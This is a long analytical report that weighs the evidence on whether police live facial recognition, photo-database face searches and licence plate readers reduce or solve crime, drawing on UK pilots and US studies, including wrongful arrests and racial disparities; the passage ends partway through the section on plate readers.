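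Fraser Sampson, a former biometrics commissioner for England and Wales, told the Guardian that the location, the time of day and the people on the watchlist all have to be right. He added that deterring shoplifters at a supermarket is quite different from catching people on public transport. British Transport Police are still looking for the right conditions. In August they moved some deployments into Underground stations and extended the trial to November, according to the force's *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*.

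The results from Essex support Sampson's point about place and time. The system produced 16 alerts from 11,776 scanned faces at one deployment and three from 22,101 at another. Alerts were ten times as frequent per face at the first, though the watchlists were almost the same length, at 2,287 and 2,280 people. Western Australian police got 15 alerts from 223,749 faces at the Perth Royal Show, an agricultural fair, or one for every 15,000 faces. Elsewhere in the trial they got one for every 4,200.

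A longer watchlist increases false alerts, and it finds more people only if those added are likely to pass the camera. For less serious offences, Essex therefore normally lists only people connected with the town where the van is parked. Old photographs also make matches less reliable, especially for children. Jennings cites European research which found this effect when a picture taken in childhood is more than five years old.

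How many people police arrest depends partly on why those people are on the list. Half of the alerts in Western Australia led police to registered sex offenders, many of whom may have been obeying their conditions. The force hasn't said how many of its 122 arrests followed alerts. Most probably did, since the arrests, conversations with sex offenders, welfare checks and false alerts add up to 287, five fewer than the total number of alerts.

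Officers also have to reach the person before he disappears into the crowd. In the resumed Essex deployments, about one alert in six led to no intervention, though the published figures don't show whether officers were busy, lost sight of the person or doubted the match.

Essex Police made many more arrests per face scanned after the pause, but some of the increase may come from a change in how faces are counted. Under the new settings, a face must appear larger in the video before it is scanned, which could reduce the number of scans even if just as many people walk past. Arrests per deployment are a fairer comparison, and they rose from 1.6 to 2.6. Better software or better choices of location could explain the rise.

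Differences between forces are even harder to attribute to software. The Western Australia Police Force planned to use the same NEC software as the Met, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025), but needed about four times as many scans per arrest as the Met did in Croydon.

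## Does live facial recognition reduce crime where police use it?

Police who use live facial recognition regularly arrest wanted people, but there is no good evidence yet that this reduces crime. The Met reported a 10.5% fall in crime around its fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. That could mean the cameras cut crime by about a fifth or had no effect, depending on which other places are used for comparison. Academics who studied the technology's use in Essex reportedly found no effect on crime.

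An arrest prevents crime only if it deters others, or if the person would have kept offending and police would not have caught them as soon by other means.

### What did the early trials measure?

The first British trials tested whether the technology could find people. The Met ran ten between August 2016 and February 2019, and *Face Recognition* (2024) gives the results of two. In Stratford, east London, in June 2018, the cameras ran for six hours and produced five alerts among about 10,000 people. Officers spoke to one person and arrested nobody. In Romford the following February, a deployment of nearly seven hours led to three arrests among 10,100 people.

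Police made arrests about four times as fast in Croydon as in Romford, mostly because the streets were busier. About 4,700 people an hour passed the Croydon cameras, compared with 1,500 in Romford. Arrests per person scanned were only slightly higher in Croydon, though Romford's three arrests are too few for a firm comparison.

Academics who studied the early trials mostly examined questions other than crime reduction. Davies, Innes and Dawson of Cardiff University studied how South Wales Police used the system to identify suspects. They concluded in 2018 that "assisted" facial recognition would be a better name than "automated", according to *Understanding bias in facial recognition technologies* (2020). In London, Fussey and Murray examined governance, human rights and the accuracy of the matches. In 2025, Yeung and Li compared several police trials and criticised their safeguards and oversight,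 according to the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’*. This work is useful for deciding how police should run a trial, but it doesn't show whether crime fell.

### What happened to crime in Croydon?

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and other street furniture at the north and south ends of Croydon's high street. Officers ran 24 operations, scanned more than 470,000 people and made 173 arrests. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences against women and girls were 21% lower, according to the force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*.

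The Metropolitan Police has been inconsistent about whether the cameras caused the fall in crime. Halfway through the Croydon pilot, the force said in *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* that the pilot had "helped drive down crime" by 12% in Fairfield ward, which covers the town centre. In the final announcement it said only that crime fell during the pilot, although Lindsey Chiswick, who leads on the technology nationally, cited the fall as a sign of how powerful the technology is. The engineering body IET then reported the Met as saying that the technology "led to" the reduction.

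The 10.5% figure comes from a before-and-after comparison with no control area. The Met chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, so some fall was likely anyway through regression to the mean. The borough had 3,214 recorded offences of violence with injury in the year to June 2025, more than any other in London, according to Inside Croydon's *Croydon is worst in London for reports of ‘violence with injury’* (2025). Croydon also has more residents than almost any other London borough, so the total overstates how dangerous it is.

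Police probably also used facial recognition vans in Croydon during some of the baseline months. They made 249 arrests with the technology there between the start of 2024 and January 2026, and only about 100 of those came from the pilot. If the vans were already reducing crime, the 10.5% figure would understate their effect.

The 21% fall is even harder to interpret. The Met highlighted it because it was the biggest fall among the types of crime it looked at, and the biggest of several results tends to be partly due to luck. Also, many offences against women happen at home, where street cameras can't deter anyone. Arresting men who breach court orders might prevent some of these offences, but the Met hasn't shown how many.

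### How does the result change with a comparison area?

Crime fell 3% across London in the year to March 2026, to 916,176 offences, according to the Greater London Authority. It fell more in some places without the Croydon cameras than in Croydon. Ives, in *Crime falling in Enfield despite continued rise of hate offences*, reported a 12.6% fall in that north London borough in the first three months of 2026.

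Other parts of Croydon did worse, at least in the pilot's last month. CrimeRadar's *Crime in South Croydon* (2026), a page built from police open data, shows 343 incidents there in March 2026, up from 250 a year earlier. The site has similar pages for Waddon, Thornton Heath, Purley Oaks and Riddlesdown, Purley and Woodcote, Coulsdon Town, and Selsdon Vale and Forestdale. Together the seven wards had 2,278 incidents, up 14% from 1,994.

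The table uses the same calculation as the relative effect size. Crime fell to 89.5% of its earlier level in the pilot area and to 97.1% in London as a whole. Dividing 89.5 by 97.1 gives 0.92, a relative fall of about 8%.

| Comparison | Change in crime there | Implied effect of the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | −10.5% |
| London, year to March 2026 | −3% | −8% |
| Enfield, January to March 2026 | −12.6% | +2% |
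| Seven other Croydon wards, March 2026 | +14% | −22% |

None of these is a good control. The London figure covers twelve months instead of six, and it includes Croydon and other places where the Met uses facial recognition. The Enfield figure covers one borough over three months. The ward figures cover one month and seven of Croydon's 28 wards, and they include antisocial behaviour, which police don't usually count as crime. Changes in individual wards ranged from a 9% fall to a 37% rise, so one month in a few wards is very weak evidence. London is the least bad comparison, but an 8% difference between one small area and a whole city could easily be unrelated to the cameras.

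The rise in other wards might be a bad sign for the pilot, because some offenders could have moved to South Croydon, which is close to the southern end of the high street. Displacement is much less likely to explain the 13% rise in incidents in Coulsdon Town, at the far end of the borough.

The Met could settle much of this by publishing monthly crime counts for the streets around the cameras, the adjoining streets and similar town centres. It promised in January to evaluate the pilot, but its final announcement gave no control area or crime counts.

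### Could the cameras have had such a large effect?

The rate of one arrest every 35 minutes covers only the time when the cameras were on. At that rate, 173 arrests represent about 101 hours of use, or 2.3% of the six months. Even if the cameras had stopped every crime while they were running, and crime was three times as frequent as usual in those hours, total crime would have fallen by only about 7%. A 10.5% fall would need some effect that lasted after the officers left.

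Cameras on lampposts could keep deterring crime between operations because they stay up, whereas vans drive away. Fixed cameras could therefore deter more crime than vans for the same number of operating hours. The Met's figures can't show whether this happens, because they don't separate days with an operation from days without one.

The arrests could also have a lasting effect by taking offenders off the streets. If the pilot area had about as much crime as Waddon or Thornton Heath, roughly 600 incidents a month, a 10.5% fall would mean about 380 fewer incidents over six months. On average, about three months of the pilot remained after each arrest. To account for the whole fall, the arrests would have had to prevent about two offences per person in that small area during those three months, with all 173 people going straight into custody. Some shoplifters offend far more often than that,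 but many of the people arrested probably don't, and courts release many suspects on bail.

The officers who attended every Croydon operation might also have reduced crime without the software. In an experiment by Ariel (2016), places that got about two more ten-minute patrol visits a day than control places had 39% less reported crime. But the Croydon operations took place only about once a week, for around four hours each, so the officers' presence alone is also unlikely to explain the whole fall. A general decline in crime, regression to the mean or other policing in the town centre seems at least as likely an explanation.

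### What did researchers find in Essex?

The evaluation in Essex addressed the question more directly. *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence* (2026), by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge, covers Essex Police's deployments between January and June 2025. According to Biometric Update, it combines three studies, one of which examines whether deployments affect crime levels.

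The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026), which opposes the technology, said the researchers found "no noticeable impact on crime" during or after deployments. Its one-line summary omits the size of the estimate and its margin of error. Essex Police have not publicly offered a different reading. In their own account of the research, they write that facial recognition helps forces prevent crime but describe only the findings on accuracy, perhaps because the document is about setting the alert threshold.

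A finding of no noticeable impact could mean that the vans don't reduce crime or that the study was too small to detect an effect. Suppose researchers looked at 40 deployments and would normally expect two recorded crimes near each one, or 80 in total (these numbers are invented). Chance alone would often produce totals anywhere from 62 to 98. If the vans prevented one crime in ten, the total would be about 72, which is within that range. The researchers could reliably detect only a fall of about 30% or more.

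Counting crimes for days or weeks after each visit gives researchers more data, but any effect probably fades after the van leaves, so the extra days may dilute the measured effect. The Essex finding is therefore good evidence against a large fall in crime around the vans only if the study covered enough crime, and it is weak evidence against a small fall. It can bear on the Croydon claim only by making a large effect from occasional deployments less plausible, and it can't rule out that fixed cameras work better.

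### How could police test the next cameras?

The Metropolitan Police said this year that it wanted fixed cameras in London's West End and Soho by December 2026, to "continue cutting crime". A simple before-and-after comparison there would be very weak evidence of the cameras' effect. Most of the West End is in Westminster, where neighbourhood crime, which includes theft and robbery, had already fallen by 36% in a year, according to Public Sector Executive. It also fell by 20% or more in five other boroughs.

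In the Mayor of London's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London* (2026), City Hall attributed the same decline, 14% across the capital, to local policing and its own record investment. More local officers and more facial recognition may both have helped, but they can't each explain the whole fall.

*Hot spot policing in England and Wales, year ending March 2023* compares crime in the same hotspots on days with and without patrols. Police could test live facial recognition the same way, provided they chose the days at random and included some with officers but no cameras.

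The hotspot researchers acknowledged a weakness in this design. If repeated patrols make offenders cautious all week, crime also falls on the comparison days and the effect seems to disappear. The Met would therefore also need to compare crime on similar streets that never get the cameras.

### Did facial recognition reduce homicide in London?

The Met has also said that facial recognition helped reduce homicides in London to 97 in 2025, when it made 1,135 arrests using the technology. Facial recognition could have helped, but these two totals alone are not evidence that it did.

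Homicide was falling outside London too. Police in England and Wales recorded 499 homicides in the year to March 2026, down 7% from 539 and the fewest since current records began in the year to March 2003, according to the ONS, the national statistics office. Those figures include London, but most forces outside it were not using live facial recognition. London also averages only about 100 homicides a year, so two consecutive years could easily differ by 14 by chance alone.

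To prevent many homicides, the arrests would have to include many people who would otherwise have killed someone. London has about seven million adults, so 97 homicides a year is roughly one for every 70,000 adults. If the people arrested were 70 times as likely to kill someone as the average adult, and all of them then spent a year in prison, the arrests would have prevented about one homicide. To prevent ten, they would have to be more than 600 times as likely to kill someone. That may be true of a few gang members, but it is very unlikely for a group that includes many people wanted for theft.

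To support its claim, the Met would first need to show how many of the 1,135 people were suspected of serious violence and how long they stayed in custody. It could then compare boroughs where it used the cameras often with similar boroughs where it rarely did. Homicides are too rare for that comparison, at about three a year in the average London borough, but stabbings and hospital admissions for assault would provide far more cases. The claim would be much more credible if serious violence fell more where police had made more of these arrests, and only after they had made them.

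### Would police have found these people anyway?

Police argue that arresting wanted people prevents their later offences, whether or not crime falls where the cameras are used. This is a better argument than one based on local crime figures. A rapist caught in Croydon might have attacked someone in another town, and a study of crime in Croydon would miss that benefit. Only 61% of the offences linked to arrests in the Croydon pilot took place in the borough.

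The argument depends on who is arrested. The Met described the more than 1,700 people it arrested across London using live facial recognition between the start of 2024 and January 2026 as "dangerous offenders". Garbett (2026) argued in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* that police mainly use it to arrest people for theft, not violent crime. Both descriptions are selective. In the first three months in Croydon, a third of the arrests were for offences against women and girls, including strangulation and sexual assault. Over the whole pilot, 37 of the 173 arrests were for breaching court conditions, which may mean approaching a victim or merely missing an appointment.

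Most of the arrests seem to have been legally sound. Of the 249 people arrested in Croydon since the start of 2024, police had charged or cautioned 193 by January 2026. Some of the others may have needed no new charge because they were wanted by a court or due back in prison. But the charges don't show how many crimes these people would have committed if they had not been arrested.

Many correct alerts don't lead to an arrest. In 16 deployments listed by Essex Police, officers stopped 118 people after correct alerts, arrested 44 of them and dealt with 49 in some other way. Some of these stops may help prevent crime, for example by reminding a sex offender that police are checking on him, but nobody seems to have measured this.

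Facial recognition is probably an efficient way to find wanted people in a busy place. The Met says it is much quicker than door-to-door enquiries. If ten officers attended each Croydon operation, about as many as Wilding saw at Hammersmith, each arrest took around six officer-hours, not counting preparation and paperwork. Detectives can easily spend that long looking for one person who has moved house. But the Met hasn't published how long it takes to find wanted people without the cameras, and police would have found some of them anyway, during a traffic stop or at a relative's home.

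The answer varies widely among the pilot's cases. One woman had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years after failing to appear in court over an assault in 2004. Police were clearly not about to find her otherwise, but nothing in the Met's account suggests that she was still committing crimes. A man of no fixed address was under a court order to prevent sexual harm, which required him to report to a police station. He failed to do so in October, and the cameras found him in January. Because he had no address for officers to visit, the technology may have made a real difference. Another man was wanted for a rape in Croydon in November and was arrested before the end of March. He might have been dangerous, but detectives also had a strong reason to look for him in other ways.

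A general problem for the police argument is that someone who steals every day, whose arrest would prevent the most crime, also gives police a new chance to catch him every day. Someone who has stopped offending can stay hidden for years, but arresting him may prevent very little. The greatest benefit comes from finding people who are both active and hard to catch, such as a violent man who keeps moving between addresses. The Met's examples suggest that the cameras find some people like this, but they don't show how many.

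An earlier arrest can also prevent less crime than it appears to. If police would otherwise have caught a burglar three months later and he would have received the same sentence, he both enters and leaves prison three months earlier, so crime falls now but may rise after his release. The gain is more certain when the suspect poses an immediate threat to a particular victim or would otherwise never have been caught.

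Police could estimate how many arrests the cameras add by checking what later happened to the people on each watchlist who were not found that day. If officers caught half of them by other means within three months, perhaps half of the people found by the cameras would have been caught in that time anyway. The comparison would be imperfect, because someone who walks down the high street is probably easier to find than someone who has left town. The Met deletes its watchlists, so it would have to keep a separate anonymised record to do this.

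## Does searching photos with facial recognition solve or prevent crime?

Police have solved individual crimes by searching photo databases with facial recognition, but nobody knows how many of those crimes they would have solved anyway. A large American study found that violence and homicide fell in cities whose police adopted the tool. Other changes in those cities could explain the result, and police in Detroit, at least, probably used the tool too rarely to have a large effect on homicide. RAND's *Finding a Broadly Practical Approach for Regulating the Use of Facial Recognition* (2025) concludes that the benefits "have yet to be measured" and weighed against the risks.

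### What did the study of 268 cities find?

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues, 2024) used a form of difference-in-differences to study 268 American cities from 1997 to 2020. Rates of felony violence and homicide fell in cities whose police adopted facial recognition, relative to other cities, and fell most in those that adopted it early. The results held up when the researchers tested for parallel trends.

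This study is better evidence than a police report on a single pilot because it has many comparison cities and counts crime across whole cities, which limits displacement. Its main weakness is that the cities chose whether and when to adopt facial recognition.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which reused the adoption figures, reports that police in 54 of the 268 cities used the tool by 2020. It refers to survey waves and to observations for 2016 and 2020, which suggests that the adoption dates come from occasional questionnaires to police departments. If so, a city that answered no in 2016 and yes in 2020 could have started at any time in between. Errors of a year or two usually make a real effect harder to detect rather than create a false one.

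Some departments' answers about whether they use facial recognition may also be wrong. *Facing the Facts*, an economics thesis at the University of Virginia (Taliaferro, 2025), reports that Boston officials said the city's police had never used it, but public records showed that detectives had used it many times. In some departments, even the leaders didn't know it was being used. Yes-or-no answers also don't distinguish a department that runs ten searches a year from one that runs thousands. A stronger test would be whether violence fell most where police ran the most searches.

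### What else changed in those cities?

Difference-in-differences alone can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of other changes in a city at about the same time, such as a new police chief or a hundred extra detectives.

Other equipment is the most obvious example. In an op-ed, Thaddeus and Natasha Johnson write that New York and Los Angeles combine facial recognition with street cameras and plate readers, and that Chicago's police link it to body cameras. Street cameras alone may reduce crime a little. Han and Oh (2025) studied 3,270 departments in *AI Adoption in U.S. Police Departments* and found that general information technology raised clearance efficiency by 3.6%. A department that modernised all its equipment at once might therefore have reduced violence even without facial recognition.

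Cities may also adopt facial recognition when violence is at a peak. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, reported that several places were loosening restrictions during a surge in crime, including New Orleans, where homicide reports had risen by 67% in two years. These decisions came after the study period, but if earlier ones followed the same pattern, regression to the mean would have produced some of the later fall. A test for parallel trends should detect a long rise before adoption but could easily miss a one-year spike, especially if researchers know the adoption date only to within a few years.

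The larger falls among early adopters are also ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues think the benefits grow with time, perhaps as detectives learn to use the tool and databases expand. But early adopters spent years with much worse software. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes accuracy improving dramatically over time, but notes that it is still much lower on surveillance images. Early adopters may have been large, well-funded departments in cities where violence would have fallen anyway.

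### Can staggered adoption distort the result?

The cities adopted facial recognition at different times, so a standard fixed-effects regression uses some cities that already have the tool as controls for cities that are just getting it. This can distort the estimate. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2021) illustrates this problem with an example that has two groups and three periods.

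Suppose two cities would each have 100 violent crimes a year without facial recognition (the numbers in this example are invented). In each city, it prevents 10 of them in the first year of use and 30 in the second, as detectives get better at using it. One city adopts it in year 2 and the other in year 3.

| City | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter | 100 | 90 | 70 |
| Late adopter | 100 | 100 | 90 |

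The regression averages two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, crime falls by 10 in the early city and doesn't change in the late one, which correctly gives an effect of −10. Between years 2 and 3, crime falls by 10 in the late city, but it falls by 20 in the early city, which now serves as the control. The second comparison therefore gives +10:

Estimated effect = [(90 − 100) − (100 − 100) + (90 − 100) − (70 − 90)] / 2 = (−10 + 10) / 2 = 0

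The tool prevented 50 crimes, yet the regression estimate is zero. If crime in the early city had fallen to 60 in year 3, the estimate would be +5, wrongly implying that facial recognition increased crime. When the benefit fades over time, the regression overstates it. If the tool prevented 30 crimes in its first year and 10 in its second, the estimate would be a fall of 40, more than the tool prevented in either year.

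If the benefits grow, as Johnson and colleagues believe, this bias would make facial recognition look less effective than it is. The bias is probably small in their study, because 214 of the 268 cities had not adopted the tool by 2020 and could serve as proper controls. At most 20% of cities used the tool in any year, so according to De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's formula, the standard regression could count a city's effect with the wrong sign only if that city had used the tool for more than 80% of the study period, or since about 2001. Few cities had it that early. Other changes in the adopting cities are a more serious reason for doubt.

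*When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?* (2025) discusses a version of the regression that estimates a separate effect for each year before and after adoption. This version should work well if the effect develops the same way in cities that adopted early and late. Comparing how it develops in the two groups would also help show whether the benefit grew or the early adopters were different from the start.

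### How many homicides could the searches prevent?

A large effect on homicide looks unlikely in Detroit, which keeps unusually detailed public records of its searches. Police there may search only in cases of violent crime or home invasion. In 2020 they made 115 requests, including 67 for aggravated assault, 37 for robbery and three for murder, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. About 60% of the requests, or roughly 69, produced a possible match.

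Ten homicides would be about 3% of Detroit's annual total at the time, which was roughly 300. For the 69 matches to have prevented that many, one in seven of the people matched would have had to be about to kill someone. This assumes that every match was correct and led to an arrest, and that police would not otherwise have caught any of these people that year. The risk in this group was far above average, because some of the assaults were probably shootings and an arrest after a shooting can prevent a revenge killing. But one in seven is still very high, and the other assumptions are much too generous.

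Deterrence could add to the effect, but only if potential killers know that police have the tool and think about it beforehand. Departments that hide their use of it lose most of that benefit. Searching more often could also have a larger effect. Police in England and Wales search far more often than police in Detroit, so Detroit's figures aren't an upper limit for every city.

The early record in New Orleans was worse. The city banned facial recognition in 2020. Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reports that the council voted 4–2 that July to let police use it for violent crimes. Between October 2022 and July 2023, police arrested no one they had identified with the tool, according to a review of police data by the firm Datalytics, which Mezha.Media relayed from the technology site Gizmodo. The figure covers only the first nine months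 and doesn't show whether police made few requests, had poor images or failed to find the suspects they identified.

Detroit's police have since almost stopped running facial recognition searches. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* reports 136 searches in 2021, the busiest year, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025. Only one of the nine produced an investigative lead. The department attributes the decline to stricter rules it accepted when it settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. It still calls the software useful, but it has no figures on how many searches have led to an arrest or conviction, so it can't say how many cases have gone unsolved because of the new rules.

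### Do police solve fewer crimes after a ban?

*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement* (Kim and Joo, 2025) found that clearance rates fell significantly after full bans on police use of facial recognition, and by similar amounts across races and genders. This is the most direct evidence that the technology helps police solve crimes, but the bans are a poor natural experiment.

One problem is the timing of the bans. Taliaferro lists 15 local bans, all between June 2019 and December 2021. During those years the pandemic disrupted police work, and protests followed the murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis, one of the cities with a ban. Comparing these cities with others accounts for the national disruption, but not for any extra disruption in the cities with bans, where residents and politicians were often especially critical of the police. If detectives there resigned or moved to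 other duties, clearance rates would have fallen even without a ban.

The bans also changed police use of the tool less than they seem to. Records of requests to the state's driving-licence database show none from police in four of the eight Massachusetts cities that later banned the tool. In other cities, officers got around the bans. San Francisco's police had other agencies attempt at least five searches for them, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by Biometric Update. If police rarely used the tool before a ban, or kept using it afterwards, the ban can't explain much of any fall in clearances.

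Banning facial recognition should have only a small effect on a whole city's clearance rate. Suppose police solve 2,000 of 10,000 crimes a year, and a ban deprives them of 60 leads that would each have solved a case. The clearance rate falls from 20% to 19.4%, a change that ordinary yearly swings could easily hide. Kim and Joo think the similar falls across races and genders challenge the idea that the technology is biased. But we would also expect similar falls if something unrelated to facial recognition had reduced detective work in general.

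Taliaferro tested whether the eight Massachusetts bans affected crime, using data from 293 cities and towns. Of the 12 crime categories in the main comparison, only vandalism changed significantly, even at the loose 10% level. It rose after the bans, but with 12 categories, about one such result is likely by chance. The estimate for all property crime ranges from a fall of about 12 offences per 100,000 residents a month to a rise of about 16, so the results don't rule out a meaningful effect in either direction.

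*A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime* (Gao, 2021), a University of Chicago thesis, compared crime in Chicago and Milwaukee before and after Chicago's police adopted facial recognition in 2013. Car theft fell by an average of 30% relative to Milwaukee, but the other seven types of crime, including homicide, did not change significantly. This is weak evidence because the study used only one control city and one year of data after adoption. Gao also notes reports that Chicago's police had downgraded crimes or left them out of their figures.

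### How does a wrong match become an arrest?

A search returns the closest faces in the database even when the offender isn't in it. An analyst may choose one and pass the name to a detective, who puts that person's photograph in a lineup with photographs of five people known to be innocent. If a witness picks the suspect, police may treat the choice as independent confirmation and make an arrest. But a face that the software rates as similar to the offender's often looks similar to the witness too, so the witness may pick the same wrong person.

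In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately 104 participants at the University of Notre Dame could identify a man in a photo lineup. Each participant learned the man's face by sorting photographs, took a one-minute break, and looked at six photographs one at a time. Some lineups included the man, while in others the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 pictures.

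| Suspect's photograph | Chose the suspect | Chose one of the other five | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Lookalike from 500 pictures | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Lookalike from 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

With the largest database, participants chose the innocent lookalike in one lineup out of five. They were also more confident in their choices than with the database of 5,000, though not significantly more than with the smallest.

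These results show that a lineup adds little evidence after a search of a large database. If half the suspects police identify this way are guilty, witnesses in 200 lineups would pick about 55 of the 100 guilty suspects and 20 of the 100 innocent ones, so more than a quarter of the suspects they picked would be innocent. With lookalikes from the smallest database, the share would be about 13%. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2025) reports that Detroit's police chief once estimated that the software misidentified suspects in 96% of cases. If that were true of the suspects in lineups, about nine in ten of those witnesses picked would be innocent. However, the 96% was an estimate, and analysts are supposed to remove most bad matches.

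The experiment used only eight men's faces, all Black, and participants could study each face for minutes, while a frightened victim may see an attacker for seconds. Police could also reduce the danger by choosing lineup photographs that look more like the offender. But police databases are far bigger than the ones in the experiment. In the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for a 2018 shop theft, the software searched 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates, from which the examiner chose the ninth.

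The lineup in that case added almost no evidence, because the shop employee who picked Williams had seen only the surveillance video, not the theft itself, and so was repeating the software's comparison. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. The victim hadn't mentioned a pregnancy and had picked her from an old photograph, although a newer one was available.

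Basic checks could have prevented many of these arrests. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) describes an investigation of eight wrongful arrests. In most of them, police failed to check things such as alibis and ignored evidence that pointed away from the suspect, in some cases DNA or fingerprints. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) now counts at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States, but the true number is probably higher because the count includes only publicly known cases. Nobody can calculate the rate of wrongful arrests per search, since local and state police don't report how many searches they run.

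### Which rules guard against it?

Since 2019, Detroit's policy has treated a match as only a lead, which officers can't use as the sole basis for an arrest. The rule didn't protect Woodruff, because police could cite the lineup as additional evidence. Under the Williams settlement, the department changed its policy in August 2024 to require independent and reliable evidence linking a suspect to the crime before police can put someone they found by facial recognition in a lineup. That evidence can't be a second look at the same face, but it might be a phone record or a sighting of the suspect's car.

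Indiana passed a similar law that took effect in 2026, but there is no federal rule. At least 15 states restrict or regulate the technology, and New Jersey requires police to tell defendants when they have used it. This gives defense lawyers a chance to challenge the match, though it doesn't prevent a wrong arrest. Milwaukee's police banned the tool for the time being, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

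The Detroit settlement also required an audit of every case since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The department told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but didn't immediately provide its findings. If the audit counts both correct and mistaken arrests, it could show how often the tool helped much better than the known scandals can.

### Does the tool widen racial gaps in arrests?

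Two studies led by Thaddeus Johnson seem to have conflicting findings about race. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates in cities whose police used facial recognition. The other, the 268-city study, found no such effect on arrests for violent offences.

The 2022 study covered arrests generally, while the later result applies only to violent offences. Officers usually have more discretion over whether to arrest someone for a minor offence than for a shooting, so facial recognition could widen the gap in arrests for minor offences without changing the gap for violent ones.

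Their designs also differ. The 2022 study compared 1,136 cities in a single year, 2016, and adjusted for measured differences between cities with and without facial recognition. But it couldn't show whether the gap was already wider in the adopting cities before they got the tool. The later study is stronger on this point because it followed the same cities over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between them. The 2022 study also found that white arrest rates were lower where police used facial recognition. There is no obvious reason a tool for finding suspects would reduce arrests of white people, so this result suggests that the two groups of cities differed in some way the adjustment missed.

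Other new equipment could also affect the later result. A study of 697 police agencies, published in Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice*, linked body cameras to fewer arrests of Black people. If cities bought body cameras and facial recognition in the same years, the cameras could have hidden a widening racial gap in arrests. But the study found no comparable reduction for more serious crimes, so body cameras probably don't explain the result for violent offences.

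The effect may also depend on the police force. Han and Oh found that surveillance AI widened racial disparities by 7.6% in departments where more than 83% of officers were white, but not in more diverse ones. They counted facial recognition and plate readers together, so either technology could be responsible.

Natasha Johnson, who worked on the 2022 study, warned of more racial profiling in a 2023 op-ed, *Police Facial Recognition Technology Can't Tell Black People Apart*. She and Thaddeus Johnson argued in their later op-ed that the real problem was how police use the technology, and that responsible use "saves lives". The 268-city study gives some support to this later view, but it can't rule out the other explanations for the fall in violence.

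Even if arrest rates don't change, mistakes can affect some groups more than others. All nine of Detroit's searches in 2025 were for Black males. Most of its searches in 2020 were too, and all but four of the people police were trying to identify that year were Black. Nearly all the innocent people at risk from a wrong match in those searches were therefore Black, and would be even if the software made errors equally often for every group. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites research showing that false matches are more common for Black people and women, which would add to the risk.

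## Do plate readers, gunshot detectors and crime centres add anything?

Plate readers help police recover stolen cars and make arrests, but in experiments they deterred no more crime than ordinary patrols. A large new study links fixed readers to a fall in car theft, though the fall may be closer to 5% than the headline estimate of 11%. Gunshot detectors alert police sooner and help them collect more evidence, but there is no good sign that they reduce shootings or help solve them. Real-time crime centres have the most encouraging results, mainly from Chicago, where better ballistics work may explain part of the improvement.

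### Do plate readers deter more crime than patrols do?

A fair test of a plate reader compares patrols that have one with similar patrols that don't. The criminologists Scott Mourtgos and Ian Adams write in City Journal that the strongest older studies are two randomised experiments with readers mounted on patrol cars. In the first, Cynthia Lum and colleagues sent officers with readers to places where many cars were stolen, and detected no effect on theft.

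The second took place in Mesa, Arizona, and its results on car theft appeared in *Combating Vehicle Theft in Arizona* (2012). For 30 weeks, a squad of four officers ran short daily operations on randomly chosen stretches of high-crime road. They used readers on some routes and checked plates by hand on others. The readers produced more arrests and more recovered cars, but car theft did not fall.

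Some other results from Mesa were odd. Reason Foundation's *Automated license plate readers require scrutiny—and due process*, a critique from a libertarian think tank, points out that on the routes where officers had checked plates by hand, car thefts and crimes against people fell in the weeks after the operations. Drug crime fell on the routes with readers but rose on the others, so some of it may have moved there. The researchers tested several types of crime over two periods, so a few such results could be due to chance.

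Piza reports that studies accounting for the effect of the patrol itself consistently find that plate readers on patrol cars add no deterrence. This makes sense, because a thief who sees a police car has reason to leave whether or not it can read plates. But these experiments involved few officers and old equipment, and they are a poor guide to fixed readers, which scan plates on the same road day and night with no officer in sight.

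### Did fixed readers reduce car theft?

Mourtgos and Adams compared 216 police agencies that installed their first Flock readers between 2017 and 2023 with agencies that had none. The typical agency that installed readers started with six cameras and had 23 after a year. West (2026), in *ALPRs and Vehicle Theft*, puts the comparison group at 3,108 agencies. Mourtgos and Adams mention 1,800, which seems to count only agencies serving populations of a similar size.

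The table shows the main results for the first year and what was happening before the cameras arrived.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Trend before installation |
|---|---|---|
| Car thefts | −11% | Already falling for four months |
| Car thefts relative to other property crime | −5.2% | Similar to the comparison agencies |
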